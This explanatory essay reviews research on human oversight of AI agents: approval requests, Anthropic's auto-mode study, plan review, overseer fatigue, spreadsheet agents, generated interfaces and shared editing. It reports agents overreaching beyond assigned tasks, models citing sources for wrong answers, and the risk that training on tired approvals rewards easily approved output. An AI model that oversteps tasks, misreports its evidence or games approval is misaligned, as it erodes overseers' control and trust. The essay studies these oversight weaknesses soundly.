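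Yan can't say why this group approved more when asked. Not every approval is a mistake, because overreach here means going beyond the assigned task, which a user may sometimes welcome. When participants had to approve every action, for example, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Of the 29 people whose rules required the agent to ask before permanently deleting an old work timesheet, 17 allowed it, which is harder to explain. The study, including questionnaires, took about 11 minutes on average and put no real money or data at risk. Yan also recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, though the gap was similar among the participants originally assigned at random.

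Participants felt highly in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least, so a product team that measured only the feeling of control would not have found a problem. The result is also relevant to Fleet, because setting a tool to "Ask" is a standing rule that postpones the decision.

Participants who approved every action also spent about eight seconds on each approval. At that pace, answering one request from each of a thousand agents would take more than two hours, so a person's attention limits how many agents they can supervise long before the software does.

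Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much lower rate of refusal. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused six of the 116 it let through, so having a person review the commands that passed the check would have added very little.

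Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't harm them. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use. Most commands are safe, so that rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, but the experiment suggests that many people aren't reading the commands.

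### Reviewing plans and stepping in

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Asking for approval once, before the work starts, might therefore get more attention from users than asking at every step.

More attention doesn't guarantee better judgement, however. In the experiment by He and colleagues, some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could intervene in each step, some could do both and some neither. The average score for how often people's trust in a plan matched its quality was 0.50 or 0.51 in all four groups. Scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the three tasks where the agent's plan was sound, and from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three where it was flawed. Most people trusted the plan either way, and being able to edit it didn't help them tell sound plans from flawed ones.

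Getting users involved did sometimes improve the work. In one task, the agent tended to choose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who could intervene in the steps got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, against 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. But people who edited plans that were already sound tended to make them worse, and taking part in either the planning or the steps took more mental effort.

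As Claude Code users gain experience, they seem to move from in the loop to on the loop on their own. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

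That is plausible, but part of the rise may be automatic, since someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt. Not every interruption is a correction, either. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The figures also don't measure how many errors passed without an interruption.

Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Chase's "question" pattern is therefore already common in practice. Its advantage over rewinding is that the user doesn't have to notice the problem first, but the agent has to identify what it is uncertain about. The travel agent in the example would never have asked about San José, because it hadn't identified the airport as uncertain.

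### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that these problems grow with use because "oversight degrades the overseer". To oversee an agent well, a person needs attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and skill in the task itself. Extended use weakens all three. The person practises the task less, loses track of the details and gets used to approving requests that are nearly always fine, so they are poorly prepared for a rare, serious failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

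This position paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of the research it cites concerns older automation or other uses of AI, such as essay writing. The testers' decline in Anthropic's study only partly fits the argument, because it happened within a single session, which suggests fatigue that a break might fix. To show a lasting loss of skill, researchers would have to spend months comparing people who oversee agents with people who still do the work themselves.

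Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while it works. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that a tired person won't read a better explanation either. Their remedies include having users record their own decision before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and having users practise regularly without AI. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

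Their argument also complicates Chase's claim that human involvement helps agents learn from people's answers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approval as a sign of success, training on tired people's approvals will favour output that is easy to approve without scrutiny. An email assistant that learns from its owner has the same weakness. If Chase is tired and approves a clumsy draft without reading it, the assistant may treat it as an example of how he likes to write.

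## Spreadsheets, generated interfaces and shared documents

Chase begins Part 3 with the spreadsheet, which lets a person look over the results of hundreds of agents at once instead of answering their requests one at a time, as in an inbox.

### An agent in every cell

The user lists items, such as companies, down the side of a spreadsheet and puts a question at the head of each column, such as how many people each company employs. A separate agent then researches the answer for each cell. Chase likes the format because most people already know spreadsheets and because it suits "data enrichment", which means filling in many attributes for many items.

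Chase first saw the spreadsheet interface in Matrices, which came out in early 2024, and then in Clay and Otto. Clay has done best of the three. It sells to sales and marketing teams, has more than 17,000 customers and reached a valuation of $7.1 billion in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clay raises $115m at a $7.1bn valuation*. Otto was probably the product later called Ottogrid, which the AI company Cohere bought in May 2025, according to Techcouver's *Cohere Acquires Vancouver’s Ottogrid to Bolster Enterprise AI Tool ‘North’* (2025). Cohere planned to build Ottogrid's tables into its own platform, according to Vantech Journal (2025). Little seems to remain of Matrices except entries in software directories.

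Chase also invested in the idea. A month after Part 3, *A 22-year-old is betting on ‘swarms of AI agents’ to radically transform* (Goldman, 2024) named him as a backer of Paradigm, another spreadsheet with an agent in each cell. One customer had already used it to fill 122,000 cells. Chase said the grid "feels frictionless" and praised Paradigm for hiding the tedious parts of the work. Those parts include the searching and reading behind each answer, which a user would need to see to check it.

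A hypothetical spreadsheet of 50 companies with 4 attributes each has 200 cells to fill. If each cell independently has a 95% chance of being right, about 10 cells will be wrong. All four cells in a row will be right 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time, so about 9 of the 50 rows will contain at least one error. A user who checks ten cells at random has roughly a 60% chance of finding no errors.

Errors tend to come in groups, because the agents in one column answer the same question and the agents in one row research the same company. If the heading "revenue" doesn't specify a year, ten errors may all fall in that column and affect ten rows. If the agents confuse a few companies with others of the same name, ten errors may fall in just three rows. A user who finds one error should check the rest of its row and column first.

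The grid makes results easy to compare. A founding year of 1890 stands out in a column of software companies, and so does an empty cell. But a wrong figure of about the right size doesn't stand out, and a column can hide that one agent counted contractors as employees and the next one didn't. To find that out, the user needs the agents' 200 traces. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, people needed 233 seconds per answer with an ordinary trace. At that rate, checking the whole sheet would take almost 13 hours, though a single fact should be quicker to check than a web task. Part 3 doesn't discuss how a user would check a cell.

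### Whether sources beside the answers help

The 95% accuracy in the invented example may be too high. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research) measured how accurately AI extracted data from published studies. The AI averaged 72.9% accuracy and got no study entirely correct. The percentages imply 78 items per study, so even a tool with 95% accuracy would complete fewer than 2% of the studies without an error. In the invented sheet, 73% accuracy would leave about 14 rows entirely correct instead of 41.

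People can still benefit from imperfect answers if they check them. In a pilot for *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers extracted data from clinical trial papers, using an AI's answers for reference half of the time. With the AI, they were right 85% of the time instead of 80% and took 83 seconds per item instead of 114. They said the answers needed checking but led them quickly to the relevant part of the paper. A randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a time saving of about 23% that was not statistically significant. Nobody made a mistake with or without the AI, so the trial can't show whether using the AI affects accuracy.

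Putting the source in the cell is an obvious remedy, but it helps only if the source supports the answer and the user opens it. SourceForge's entry for Matrices advertises several sources and "honest confidence scores" for every answer.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) found that models can cite sources for wrong answers. The researchers deliberately put errors into a table of facts from published documents and asked a language model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed 40 cells that were wrong because entries had been swapped between columns and between rows, and it cited page numbers to support them. The model was checking a table rather than filling one in, but an AI spreadsheet could also show a user a wrong value with a page number beside it.

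Showing people good evidence doesn't always change what they do either. *PaperTrail* (2026) gave 26 researchers AI-written answers about scholarly papers, with either ordinary citations or a display that compared each claim with evidence in the source. The detailed display made them trust the answers less, but they edited the text in much the same way. The paper attributes this to time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface. *HoT* (2025) found that highlighting the supporting facts helps people judge answers faster, but it also refers to earlier findings that misleading citations lead users to trust wrong answers. *Facets, Taxonomies, and Syntheses* (2025) studied a tool that fills in tables about research papers and lets users check the papers' text. It reports that users' effort shifts from operating the tool to interpreting its output.

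### One agent that pauses as it fills the sheet

A designer can also have a single agent build the sheet in steps and wait for the user after each one. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such an agent, PISTA, in Microsoft Excel. PISTA pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. It shows the formula, the formula's input cells and the cells it fills. Sixteen participants did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and summarised them.

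Participants understood PISTA's work better than the plain agent's. When asked what the agent had done and why, they made 4.38 relevant points on average with PISTA and 2.94 with the plain agent, a statistically significant difference. They also found slightly more problems with PISTA, 2.12 per session against 1.75, though the paper reports no significance test for this. The finished work was about equally good, with 53% of the requirements met using PISTA and 50% using the plain agent.

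They also trusted PISTA more. Sabouri and colleagues argue that taking part in the work gives people grounds for trust, and the better explanations support that. But one participant said that trusting it more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. That was risky, because nearly half the requirements were unmet. Like Linus Lee, the researchers didn't vary the agent's reliability to see whether trust changed with it.

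Planning before the work starts had a similar result. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) gave an Excel agent a "Plan Mode", in which it asks questions and then writes a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. The user can edit the plan and run only part of it before looking at the sheet. The 24 participants preferred this to an agent that started immediately, and they made fewer refinements afterwards, but the final workbooks did not differ notably. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel Copilot.

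### Interfaces that a model writes or selects

Chase uses "generative UI" for two things. In one, the model writes the interface itself, as in WebSim, where it produces the page's HTML. In the other, the model makes a tool call and the program displays a component that developers built beforehand. For example, when the model requests a forecast, the program shows the result on a weather map.

Interface code written by a model can display almost anything, but Chase warned that its quality varied and that the result could look "a bit wild or unpolished". Ready-made components look polished but limit the model to what developers have built.

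The choice also affects what a user has to check. Developers can test the weather map in advance, so the likely faults are in the data, such as a forecast for the wrong city. When the model writes the page, the code can be wrong too. Suppose a model writes a mortgage calculator with sliders. A loan of $200,000 at 6% over 30 years costs about $1,199 a month, but if the code includes only the interest, the page shows $1,000. The figure still changes as expected when the user adjusts the loan or the interest rate, and the only clue to the error is that the slider for the number of years has no effect.

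Such a fault would be worse in an approval form. A model that writes the form asking whether to send an email can leave out the recipient, whereas a developer can make sure that a fixed form always shows it.

Generated interfaces have become much more polished since 2024. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini models write a complete web page in reply to each of 92 prompts. Code errors appeared in 29% and 60% of the outputs from two Gemini 2.0 models, but in none from Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. The count doesn't cover false statements on working pages. Raters preferred the generated page to an ordinary chat reply 82.8% of the time and the chat reply 13.9% of the time. When the alternative was a page by a professional web developer, they preferred the generated page 35.3% of the time and the developer's 50.0%. The raters saw finished pages and didn't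 have to wait the minute or two that a page can take to generate.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, found a similar preference with a system built on LangChain's OpenCanvas. The system combines the two approaches, because the model writes code but can also use ready-made parts such as maps and charts. Across 100 queries, people preferred the generated interface to chat with Claude 3.7 in 84% of cases and to chat with GPT-4o in 69%. The test put Claude at a disadvantage compared with ordinary use, because the researchers removed the interactive content it had added to 26% of its replies. The gap was widest on looks, where the generated interface won 89% of the comparisons with Claude and chat won 3%. By subject, the preference was strongest, at 93.8%, for data analysis and visualisation, where a wrong number can do real damage.

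*AlignUI* (2026) collected 720 preferences from 50 people about how predictable, efficient and open to exploration an interface should be. When a model used these preferences as a guide, people rated its interfaces as closer to what they wanted.

All three experiments measured what people liked, so their results don't show whether generated interfaces help people notice errors. A chart can make an odd value easier to spot than it would be in a paragraph, but an attractive layout may also make a wrong figure more convincing. Researchers could test this by planting the same errors in generated pages and in plain replies, then counting how many people catch them.

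### Editing the same document

The last interface in Part 3 is a shared document, like a Google Doc with an agent as one of the collaborators. Campos distinguishes this from background work by concurrency, meaning whether the person and the model work at the same time. In a shared document they often do, each building on what the other has just written.

The two arrangements need different displays. Someone who writes alongside an agent may need to see small changes as they happen, from single tokens (the fragments of text a model produces) to whole paragraphs. Someone who comes back to a background agent's work may need a summary or highlighted changes. A shared document may also need to merge simultaneous edits automatically. In his 2024 interview with Sequoia Capital, Chase called this kind of interface "pretty complicated" to get working. He also described a simpler version, in which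 the person leaves all their comments at once and the agent then deals with them together.

Suppose an invitation contains the paragraph "The workshop is on 3 May. Lunch is included." The user changes the date to 10 May. Meanwhile the agent, which read the paragraph a few seconds earlier, replaces all of it with "Join us on 3 May for a workshop with lunch." The program can combine these edits in several ways:

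| What the program does | What happens to the paragraph |
|---|---|
| Keeps whichever edit arrives last | If the agent's arrives last, the date is 3 May again and the user's correction is gone |
| Merges the edits character by character | The agent's sentence still has the wrong date, and a stray "10" may appear beside it |
| Holds the agent's edit as a suggestion | The user's version stays, and the user decides what to do with the agent's |
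| Gives the agent the new text and has it try again | The agent will probably write "10 May", but it may have to start over whenever the user types |

An automatic merge can ensure that everyone sees the same text, but not that the text is right. Edits to different paragraphs can also clash. If the agent adds further down that registration closes "on 26 April, a week before the workshop", the program can merge that with the new date without flagging a conflict, leaving the invitation with inconsistent dates. The risk grows the longer the agent takes between reading and writing, and the more text it replaces at once.

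Chase names Geoffrey Litt and the research lab Ink & Switch as the leading thinkers on such collaboration, and calls their Patchwork project a great example of it. Patchwork explores version control for writing. Writers make changes on a branch, as programmers do, which is a separate copy they can compare with the original before merging the two. An agent can rewrite the invitation on its own branch without changing the user's text, but someone still has to notice the two dates when the branches are merged.

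PISTA also uses branches. If a user's edit affects later steps, the agent redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old one for comparison. Fifteen of the 16 participants used branching, more than used any other feature in the paper's count. Sabouri and colleagues also suggest showing changes by their meaning, so that a formula that fills 500 cells appears as one change instead of 500. For documents, they would show the purpose of an edit instead of every altered character. That would make a long revision easier to follow, but a label such as "made the invitation friendlier" could hide a changed date.

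In both spreadsheet studies, the person and the agent mostly took turns. Kumar and colleagues split their agent in two because a single agent sometimes tried to edit the sheet when it was meant to be planning. The planning half can read the workbook but not change it. Taking turns avoids most conflicts, but the results therefore don't show how well people keep track of an agent that edits alongside them.

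By January 2026, Chase too was describing something closer to taking turns. In his later interview with Sequoia Capital, he said that agents now change so many files that "having some way to view that state is really important". He liked that Anthropic's Claude Cowork has the user choose a folder for the agent to work in, which makes it clear where the work is. The shared workspace could also be a Google Drive or a page in Notion, a note-taking program. The user starts the agent, leaves it to work, then comes back to chat with it while looking at what it has changed. Chase thinks this suits work where the agent writes a first draft, such as code or a research report, for a person to review.

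Like the spreadsheet, the files in a shared workspace contain the agent's results but not necessarily how it reached them. The user also has to open the files. Chase said he "sometimes" looks at the code after Claude Code finishes a task.
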